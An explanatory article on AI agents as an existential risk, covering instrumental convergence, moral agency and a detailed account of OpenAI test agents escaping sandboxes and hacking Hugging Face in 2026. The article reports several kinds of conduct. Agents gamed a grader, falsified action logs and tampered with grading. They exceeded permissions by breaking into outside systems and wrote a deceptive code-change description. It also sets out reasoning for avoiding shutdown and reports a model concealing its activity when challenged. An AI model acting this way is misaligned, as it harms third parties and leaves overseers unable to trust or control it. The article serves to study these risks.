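# Self-Directing and Self-Improving AI Agents as an Existential Risk

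## What is the worry about self-directing AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code, browsers and accounts, without a person approving each step. Some researchers, including some who build agents, think they could cause human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. They argue that systems able to do great damage, but unable to weigh it morally, may end up deciding what work to do, and that there may be too many of them, working too fast, for anyone to supervise.

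People have set the goals of their machines and answered for what the machines do since AI became a formal field in 1956. The worry about self-directing agents is that this may not continue. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) separates this worry from job losses and from familiar abuses of AI, such as deepfakes or the manufacture of prohibited weapons, in which a person still chooses the goal.

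### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that a model cannot break into anything on its own. Software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness, turns its text into action. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this software into prompts (the instructions the model receives), memory, tools and control logic.

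The control logic is usually a loop, which Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes in three steps. First, an ordinary computer program sends the model a description of the goal and the current situation, and prompts it for the next action. The program then carries out whatever the model suggests. Finally, it records what happened and starts again. The software developer Simon Willison describes the same loop more briefly as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

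For example, an Australian tech worker who wanted a place in a popular gym class asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list, according to Mint's *Your wish is an AI agent's command*. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agents of this type as having access to the user's files and online services. For a task like this, the loop might run as follows. The scaffold sends the model the request, a list of available tools (a browser, the user's gym login) and anything useful from memory, such as the name of the gym. The model produces an instruction to open the booking page. The scaffold opens the page and returns its contents to the model, which then produces another instruction. This continues until the model reports success or gives up. Nobody has written a program for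 this particular task, so the model plans as it goes, using what the scaffold returns at each step.

The Australian's agent found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's booking. The harm was small, and one newspaper anecdote proves little about agents in general. But the larger worry rests on the same division of labour, in which a person chooses the goal and the agent chooses the method.

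An agent's reach depends on what its owner connects to it. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let its model Claude move a cursor and click buttons, working from screenshots of a user's desktop (Scientific American). By February 2026 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis was describing mornings when he woke to eight hours of finished work. His agent had organised his files, drafted three project plans and booked his travel (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

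An agent's tools can also include other agents. One copy of a model splits a job into parts, writes instructions for other copies and collects their results. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) gives managers the example of Anthropic's research feature for Claude, which uses teams of agents to search the web and work through complex questions. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, estimates in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that people can keep track of perhaps ten at once. Even if the real limit were a hundred times higher, no one could keep track of the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a single mathematical problem.

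A self-directing agent chooses its own subtasks, methods or further tasks, and may assign work to other agents. "Chooses" here means only that the model's output determines the next step, without a person deciding it. Ethan Mollick (2026) writes in *Agency and Agents* that until recently people generally had to decide what work to give AI systems, even those that could do hours of work, but that this is "no longer always true".

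People disagree about whether such a system should be called an "agent". Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that AI researchers have for decades viewed all their systems as agents, some of them very simple. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper (2026), likewise defines agency broadly, as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and distinguishes kinds and levels of it. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* uses a narrower definition, the capacity to originate one's own goals. Its simple test is whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values, and it says today's systems do not qualify. The worry applies even to systems that are agents only in the broader sense. An agent whose only goal is the one its user typed in can still cancel a stranger's booking,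 and Mail & Guardian points out that a system needs neither consciousness nor human-like intent to break a goal into tasks and act on them.

### Toddlers with power tools

An informal comparison likens AI agents to toddlers with power tools. A toddler who picks up a circular saw means no harm, but the saw cuts as well for a child as for a carpenter, and the child cannot foresee what the cut will do or understand why it matters. An agent's tools are code, passwords and network connections. It can use them with great skill but lack any judgement about when to leave them alone, so it can do harm without malice.

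The phrase has no known author, though each half has appeared in print separately. The journalist Sharon Goldman spent a week finding out what happens when agents run around the clock, and wrote in *The messy reality of running AI agents* that it was like minding a toddler or, at best, a junior intern. She was writing about supervision and reliability, not extinction. The other half appears in AI Village's *Agents Are Powertools*, which describes language models as a programmer's power tools and agents as a way to put them into everybody's hands. The unskilled user in that essay is a human being.

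Newport compared giving long-running agents hacking tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog and later, as the agents grew more powerful, to mounting Gatling guns on a pack of horses in Times Square. He was describing only agents that have hacking tools, run for days without human supervision, lack the model's usual refusals, and face few or no checks on what the program will execute. He does not believe that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten human existence. One can therefore accept his comparisons without concluding that such agents are an existential risk.

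Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Mail & Guardian gives three ways it can arise: the goal is incomplete, the constraints are weak, or a strategy that nobody foresaw works. All three fit the gym case. The case is also an example of specification gaming, which means meeting the literal measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose. The man moved up the waiting list, but the list no longer worked as it was meant to.

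Writers disagree about the source of such behaviour. Newport attributes it to the unpredictability of language models and to careless set-ups. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead attributes it to training. It argues that developers' methods reward models for cheating in any way that escapes notice during training, and that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven and more like agents. If unpredictability is the main cause, stricter checks on what the program executes should prevent much of the behaviour. If the pressure to succeed produces it, better agents may show more of it, and in forms that are harder to spot.

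Developers try to contain the risk during tests with a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from outside systems. Mollick explains that in hacking tests, each agent usually has a separate space with no access to the internet or to other agents. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

An escape of that kind falls short of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Loss of control is lasting when they cannot regain that ability. Existential catastrophe goes further and means human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has proposed a model of how loss of control could lead to existential catastrophe, in which AI agents seek power in ways that nobody intended.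 *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses this model as its framework.

People in the industry often use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a post that Newport reproduces. There is no scientific way to determine such odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions. The estimates also concern different events, since some people mean literal extinction and others mean a wider kind of collapse.

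### Choosing the work and improving the worker

A self-directing agent decides for itself what to do next. Recursive self-improvement is a separate process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. An intelligence explosion would be recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round and soon produces systems far more capable than humans.

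An agent can direct itself without improving itself, and the reverse is also possible. The gym agent directed its own work, but nothing in the story suggests that its underlying model became more capable. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could improve itself because it stored its own rules of thumb as code and could generate, modify and test them. As Ren and colleagues recount, its practical success depended heavily on the user, who steered it by interpreting the results and pruning unproductive lines by hand.

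Developers, or the agent itself, can change a modern agent by updating its model or its scaffold. Model updates are slow and lasting, while Ren and colleagues describe scaffold updates as typically faster and easier to reverse. An agent that saves a note on how to handle a booking site has improved its scaffold. This is self-improvement in a modest sense, and it becomes recursive only if the improvement makes the agent better at finding further improvements.

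In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a simple experiment that an ordinary user could run. He asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and gave it no real detail on how to proceed. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it, which Conitzer attributes largely to his limited computing resources. The experiment shows that an agent can carry out many of the steps of building a model, but leaves open whether it can build one more capable than itself.

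A working group that Conitzer joined in October 2026, at an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, quickly found that it needed a clearer definition of how much AI must do before a process counts as recursive self-improvement. If AI only has to speed up some of the steps while people do others, the process has already begun. Under a stricter definition, AI would do all the work and people would only supply hardware or approve proposals. Conitzer doubts that approval would mean much once the people giving it no longer understood the proposals. According to Ya Libnan's *When the creators of Artificial Intelligence ask for time* (2026), OpenAI says that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today.

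The worry is most serious when an agent both directs and improves itself. People have time to learn how a self-directing agent behaves if its abilities stay fixed. When AI improves under close human direction, someone can still decline to start the next round of improvement. An agent that chooses the research and becomes more capable through it would weaken both safeguards.

### An old argument and a new programme

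The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, and that human intelligence "would be left far behind" (quoted in Conitzer).

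Good attached a condition to his claim about the last invention, quoted in the newsletter Telling the Future, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Ren and colleagues open their survey with Good's sentence but leave out the condition. Yet the whole present dispute is about this condition, because Good's reasoning about machine design gives no ground for expecting docility, which has to come from something else.

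In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create machines of superhuman intelligence that could improve their own abilities. He called the result a singularity, a point past which old models of the world no longer apply, and thought it would end the human era and might cause human extinction. No such machine existed when the thirty years ended in 2023. Telling the Future traces the word "singularity" to a remark by John von Neumann, which the mathematician Stanisław Ulam reported in 1958, about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history.

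For most of this period the idea had little to do with practical engineering. Good offered no algorithm, but in 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one, the Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change raises its expected success. Older self-modifying systems had to search through vast spaces of low-level code or numerical weights, which limited them. Language models narrowed the search, because a system can now describe and test a change to itself in ordinary language.

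In 2026 companies began to treat recursive self-improvement as a goal. Conitzer lists start-ups devoted to it, including one named Recursive, and notes that the largest AI companies are also giving it serious thought. Some of the warnings come from inside those companies. In September the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that humanity may lose control over unconstrained AI self-improvement.

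A company's plans to build self-improving AI are weak evidence that it will succeed, as Conitzer acknowledges. He notes that some of these companies may soon sell shares to the public, and he finds less direct evidence for self-improvement than for the hacking abilities of current systems. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls self-improving AI a warmed-over trope from the 1960s that lets people avoid the technical details. However, well-funded organisations are now testing whether it can be built.

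The worry involves several questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others. The first is whether agents without moral judgement are dangerous. Newport says they are, and expects "cyber mayhem" from them. The second is whether people are losing control of such agents or dealing with failures that they can still detect and repair. The third is whether AI research done by AI accelerates or fizzles out after producing somewhat better AI, a possibility that Conitzer leaves open. Disaster does not require acceleration, since people could also hand over control slowly, but acceleration would give them less time to notice and correct a mistake. The last question is whether companies could stop building these agents. Newport thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI could give up the dangerous kind today at almost no cost to their projected revenue. If he is right, it is still unclear why they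 have not done so and whether anyone could make them.

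## Can an agent be dangerous without being a moral agent?

Moral agency is the capacity to understand moral reasons, to act on them and to answer for failing to do so. A healthy adult has this capacity, but a toddler has yet to develop it. The comparison of AI agents to toddlers holding power tools assumes that the agents lack it too. Philosophers disagree about whether they do, but most of the danger is the same either way.

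### What moral agency requires

On the usual account, a moral agent meets three conditions. It understands moral reasons, so it can see why cancelling a stranger's booking is unfair, not just that a rule forbids it. It uses that understanding to control its actions. And it is fit for blame, meaning that resentment or punishment would be deserved as well as useful.

Language models do best on understanding. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tried an example of Stuart Russell's on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Thorstad calls far from the best. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without creating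 needless harm. That is some evidence of understanding, although a model trained on human writing might also reproduce the answer people usually give.

Control is harder to establish, because GPT-4o only had to answer in this exchange. An agent in the middle of a task has tools and a measure of success to meet, and it may not act the way its answers suggest. Hardly anyone thinks that today's agents deserve blame.

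Some philosophers set the bar lower. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that an artificial system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They first fix a "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. At that level, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

- interactivity: it changes its state in response to a stimulus;
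- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Morality is then a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

The agent that moved its user up a gym waiting list arguably has all three properties. It responded to a request, kept working without further prompting and, if it saved notes to its memory, changed how it would respond next time. If the observer sets the threshold at zero cancellations of other people's bookings, the agent is evil in Floridi and Sanders's sense, whether or not it understood anything. The same approach lets them treat animals and organisations as moral agents. They say its main drawback is that artificial systems count as moral agents too. Their definition is useful for deciding which system to stop, but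 it leaves out blame, which is a large part of what most people mean by moral agency.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies that the designer's view of a system matters as well as the user's. If an agent follows a fixed table of rules that it cannot modify, the designer can see that it is not a moral agent and bears full responsibility for what it does. Agents built on language models are harder to classify because the model's numerical weights usually stay fixed while it works, much like such a table, but no designer wrote them by hand or can tell from reading them what the model will produce.

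Others hold the stricter view that moral agency requires consciousness. They argue that an agent must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. An AI system without feelings could give good answers and rank "avoid pain" above "save time", but on this view it would not value anything, and so it could not act for moral reasons.

A different requirement is answerability. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense that is answered by the agent's reasons for acting. A language model can always produce an answer to "Why?", but the answer may have little to do with what caused the act. Brey (2014) expects that some future robots may be able to deliberate about morality yet lack important features of human agents. He would call technologies "moral factors", things that make a moral difference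 to what happens without being moral agents.

### Moral and legal agency

A court may not need to know whether an AI system is a moral agent. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) classifies agency by nature, mode and locus.

Agency is either moral or legal in nature, a distinction Fourie takes from Kant. For Kant, morality concerns a person's inner motives, while law concerns whether each person's choices can coexist with everyone else's. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. It goes beyond legal personhood, which is the status of having rights and duties. A toddler, for example, is a legal person but cannot sign a contract. Agency also has a mode, which is individual or collective, and a locus, the kind of being that has it, which is human or non-human. These three distinctions give eight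 combinations.

| Nature | Mode | Locus | Example | Fourie's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who can sign contracts | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation blamed for an atrocity | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people in a dispute over reparations | Contested |
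| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A corporation with moral duties of its own | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An animal, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI technology qualifies as an individual moral agent. He leaves open whether the law might one day treat some AI systems as legal agents, as it already treats corporations. A corporation can owe damages without anyone having to settle whether it has a mind. Fourie's discussion of AI concentrates on individual agents, a category that doesn't fit ten thousand copies of one model working on a single problem very well.

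### Why a harmless goal can favour harmful means

To do damage, an agent needs only to select actions that advance a goal. Clark calls this "competence aimed at a goal" in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it an influential formulation in 2012. To reach the conclusion that such agents threaten humanity, the argument needs four steps:

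1. An agent can have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Some things would help with a wide range of goals: continued operation, an unchanged goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.
3. Intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things.
4. They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses its power over its future.

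Suppose a company gives an agent 100 hours to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, on a computer that produces a million digits an hour. If the agent works straight through, it ends with 100 million digits. If it instead spends the first ten hours getting access to nine more such computers, it can run all ten for the remaining 90 hours and produce 900 million. Now suppose someone plans to switch everything off after 50 hours. The ten computers would produce only 400 million digits by then, so preventing the shutdown would add 500 million. The goal is harmless, but the digits count the same whether the agent rented the extra computers or broke into them.

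The result depends on the goal being open-ended. If the company had asked for only one million digits, as soon as possible, the original computer would have finished in an hour, and searching for other computers would have wasted time. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* makes this point with an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk quickly. Such an agent has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, since that would delay the delivery.

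Gallow's main complaint is that the argument wrongly moves from what would be useful to have to what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with many of his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could gain resources with very few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent does not want, so the reply makes an assumption about the agent's desires that the orthogonality thesis rules out. That answer works when nobody knows the agent's goal, but it is weaker for the agent calculating pi, because its goal is known and the drawback is ten hours of time.

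To find out what we could predict from an agent's rationality alone, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent with random desires. Each possible outcome has a randomly drawn number for how well it would satisfy the agent, and the draw favours no outcome over any other. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected satisfaction, which is the sum of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is given the action. In a one-off choice between two actions, such as seizing more computers or leaving them alone, the agent is equally likely to choose either.

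With more options or later choices, Gallow finds three biases:

- The agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with one certain outcome gets its score from a single draw, while an action with many possible outcomes averages several draws, which pulls its score towards the middle. When there are three or more actions, extreme scores win more often.
- It leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and could first adopt new desires that would make it take prize A. If it keeps its present desires, it gets the better of two outcomes by its own lights. If it changes them, it gets only one. With three independent draws from the same distribution, keeping wins two times in three.
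- It leans towards actions that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, the chance that today's is the best of the five is only one in five.

None of these is a bias towards gaining resources or staying alive. An agent that prefers to have further choices might even play Russian roulette repeatedly, if surviving each round brings another decision and the safe option ends the game. Gallow concludes that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

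The weak point in Gallow's argument is the assumption that an agent's goals are drawn at random, and he has said in online comments that he would expect an objection there. Developers do not choose goals at random. As Gallow grants, training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Whether this is reassuring depends on the task. An agent fetching milk has little use for extra resources, but people also ask agents to earn as much as possible or to find as many security flaws as they can. Extra resources help with those goals, as they do with calculating pi.

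Other researchers have tried to prove the thesis mathematically. In Alexander Turner and colleagues' model (2021), an agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward. They show that under most ways of assigning the rewards, the agent does better by moving to states from which it can reach many others. It can reach no other states from shutdown, so under most assignments it does better by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that one could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same reasoning, the agent would then do better under most assignments by entering Dreamland. Either the danger is easy to fix, or the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

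Thorstad disputes most strongly the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Morality therefore matters to the argument, because conscience is one of the things that stop people from pursuing whatever would be useful to them, and an agent without a conscience lacks that restraint. But restraint does not require full moral agency. An agent that reliably avoided breaking into computers, for whatever reason, would be safer than one that could explain why it is wrong and did it anyway.

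*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Bostrom's and Thorstad's. It argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may not predict much, because we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

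These objections leave a narrower claim, that an agent has reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown if its goal is open-ended, doing so takes little effort, and nothing else it pursues weighs against it. We can't tell from the philosophical argument whether developers will build many agents like that, because that depends on training and commerce. An agent can also cause smaller harms without seeking power. As far as anyone knows, the agent in the gym case wasn't seeking power when it cancelled a booking.

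### Who answers for an agent?

A person may refrain from burglary because it is wrong, because they fear prison or because they care what the neighbours would think. None of this restrains a system that has no conscience and no liberty or reputation to lose. An agent that plans ahead might take the threat of shutdown into account, but only as an obstacle to its goal, and it could avoid shutdown by hiding a harmful act instead of refraining from it. Developers can penalise harmful behaviour in training, which changes the model so that it behaves that way less often. This is more like repairing a machine than deterring a criminal, and it works only on behaviour the developers notice. Clark compares the problem to Plato's story of the Ring of Gyges, in which a ring that makes its wearer invisible raises the question of whether anyone would stay just if no one could see them.

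If the agent does not deserve blame, perhaps someone else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that traditional accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have clear and direct consequences, and that technology complicates this picture. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. He described four types of learning system and how the designer loses control of each. He argued that nobody then has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them, and that blaming someone anyway would offend our sense of justice.

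The gym case is somewhat like this. The user, the developers and the booking company all contributed to the cancellation of a stranger's booking, but none of them chose to cancel it. The user asked whether his agent could move him up the list. The people who wrote OpenClaw had probably never heard of the gym, and whoever trained the underlying model did not know what this user would ask for. The booking company left a flaw in its system.

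Matthias's critics reply that developers and deployers remain responsible because they chose to build or deploy such a system. Someone who parks a lorry on a hill without the handbrake is responsible for the crash even if they could not know which car it would hit. Western University's *We the Doomers*, a teaching post by an engineering professor, points out that an agent's goal has always come from outside it. In a company, for example, a product manager turns requirements into goals. The post warns that computer scientists who study only the agent overlook the people and institutions behind it, though it concedes that those institutions may be too weak to exercise control. Fourie would consider legal agency for some AI systems, but only as an extra layer of accountability that leaves developers, owners and deployers responsible.

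This reply deals better with liability than with blame. The law can make a company pay for harm it did not choose, even where everyone involved was careful and nobody deserves resentment, and this gives the company a reason to take care. But liability applies only after harm has occurred, so it gives little protection against a catastrophe that would leave no court to award damages.

### Three ways for an agent to go wrong

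People often describe a harmful agent as having no moral judgement, but that covers several different failures. Take again the agent that cancels a stranger's booking:

- **Ignorance:** the model does not register that the act is wrong. The cancellation is just a step towards the top of the list.
- **Indifference:** the model registers that the act is wrong, but this has no effect on what it does.
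- **Misjudgement:** the model wrongly concludes that the act is permitted, perhaps because it treats the booking site as a mock-up built for a test, or treats the user's request as permission.

"Registers" here means that the model has the information and can use it, for example to answer a question. It does not imply consciousness. More teaching might cure ignorance, and clearer information about permissions might cure misjudgement, but neither would do much for indifference, which requires changing what moves the agent to act.

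The simplest test is to describe the act to the same model in a separate conversation and ask whether it is wrong. If the model cannot answer, ignorance is a likely explanation. Thorstad's exchange about tumours is such a test, and it is evidence against ignorance in one extreme case. The exchange cannot detect indifference, because the model had no opportunity to act. A better test would interrupt an agent just before it cancels the booking, ask it whether cancelling is wrong, and then let it continue.

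A tester could check whether the agent misjudged the situation by telling it that the site is live and a real person holds the booking. An agent that had misjudged the situation would probably then stop, while an indifferent one would probably carry on. The tester should supply only the facts and not an order, since a direct ban might stop any agent that follows instructions, even an indifferent one.

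Testing the agent both when it appears to be watched and when it does not would also help. An agent that believes an act is permitted has no reason to behave differently when someone is watching. Concealment is therefore evidence against both ignorance and misjudgement, though not conclusive evidence. Fourie recounts a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This suggests the model had registered that people would object, though not necessarily that the act was wrong.

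Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a remark such as "this is probably a simulation" suggests that the model misjudged its situation. But the remark may not reflect the real cause of the act. A tester can check by removing whatever makes the task look like a simulation and running it again many times. Examining the model's internals would be more direct, but Thorstad acknowledges that even current systems remain hard to interpret.

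Thorstad's own case depends on the results of such tests. He argues that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal. Better understanding should make models safer if they generally act on it, but it would only help an indifferent model predict which of its actions people would try to stop.

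## What have AI agents done outside their instructions?

Agent misbehaviour is an action outside an agent's instructions or permissions that people can still detect, stop and largely repair. The cancelled gym booking was a small example. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute each reported more serious misbehaviour, in which agents they were testing broke into, or tried to break into, the computers of people uninvolved in the tests.

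The agents in all three cases were taking hacking tests, so they had instructions to attack something. The testers had also switched off the classifiers, automatic filters that normally block dangerous activity, to see the full extent of what the models could do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

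Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. It describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI set the dates and questions they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text.

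The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent is told about a flaw in a piece of software and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other route. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal store.

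About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the named flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

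On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could use the software store to leave messages for other agents, and asked them for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon learned how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never set up such a check, but most of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around it.

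The agents divided the work. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and wrote about 10% of all assignments while it was active. It had other agents try to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and tamper with the grading. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts so that the others could learn from the results.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of those already established on the message board. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

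The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of connected machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they reached only five datasets of customer content, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Its investigators identified about 17,600 separate actions by the agents. California claims in a lawsuit that the repairs occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The agents also misused an account at a company that OpenAI does not name and took over an application set up by a customer of the cloud provider Modal.

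### Ten weeks of warning signs

OpenAI's report shows that the behaviour began long before the attack.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training tried to reach files they needed, left notes for each other in the software store, and eventually got onto the internet | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test took administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
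| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy use made the store crash | Security staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, added restrictions and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the attack |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained high-level access to OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and, a day later, to connect its agents with the attack |

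Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July the two companies compared what they knew and found that OpenAI's agents had collected some credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. Part of the difficulty was that the agents were taking a hacking test, and probing a network for weak points is much of what such a test involves. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI thought the activity on 27 June was part of the evaluation. In early July, staff fixed the weakness that had given the agents control of the store, but the managers responsible for security incidents did not yet understand why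 it mattered that agents were talking to each other.

### What were the agents after?

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were cheating by looking for solutions online, and Hugging Face's investigators also believed the agents were looking for reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

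The second explanation, that the agents were looking for information about their examiner, fits the evidence better. The agents could already calculate their flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution to steal. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' written reasoning before each action, in about 1,300 transcripts, while Hugging Face had only the traces left on its servers. Under both explanations the agents were trying to get a passing score, but the difference matters for prevention because keeping answer keys out of reach would not stop an agent that is looking for information about its examiner.

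Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the three ways for an agent to go wrong, their behaviour looks most like indifference. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. This evidence contradicts early reports, which suggested that the agents did not understand what they were doing. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

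At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts also showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned only about deceiving the automated scorer, never about deceiving people. But one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description that could have fooled a human reviewer. Someone closed the request without accepting the change.

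OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, a model that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its task. It also found that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which made the model more likely to cheat again. During one of the training runs for the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often.

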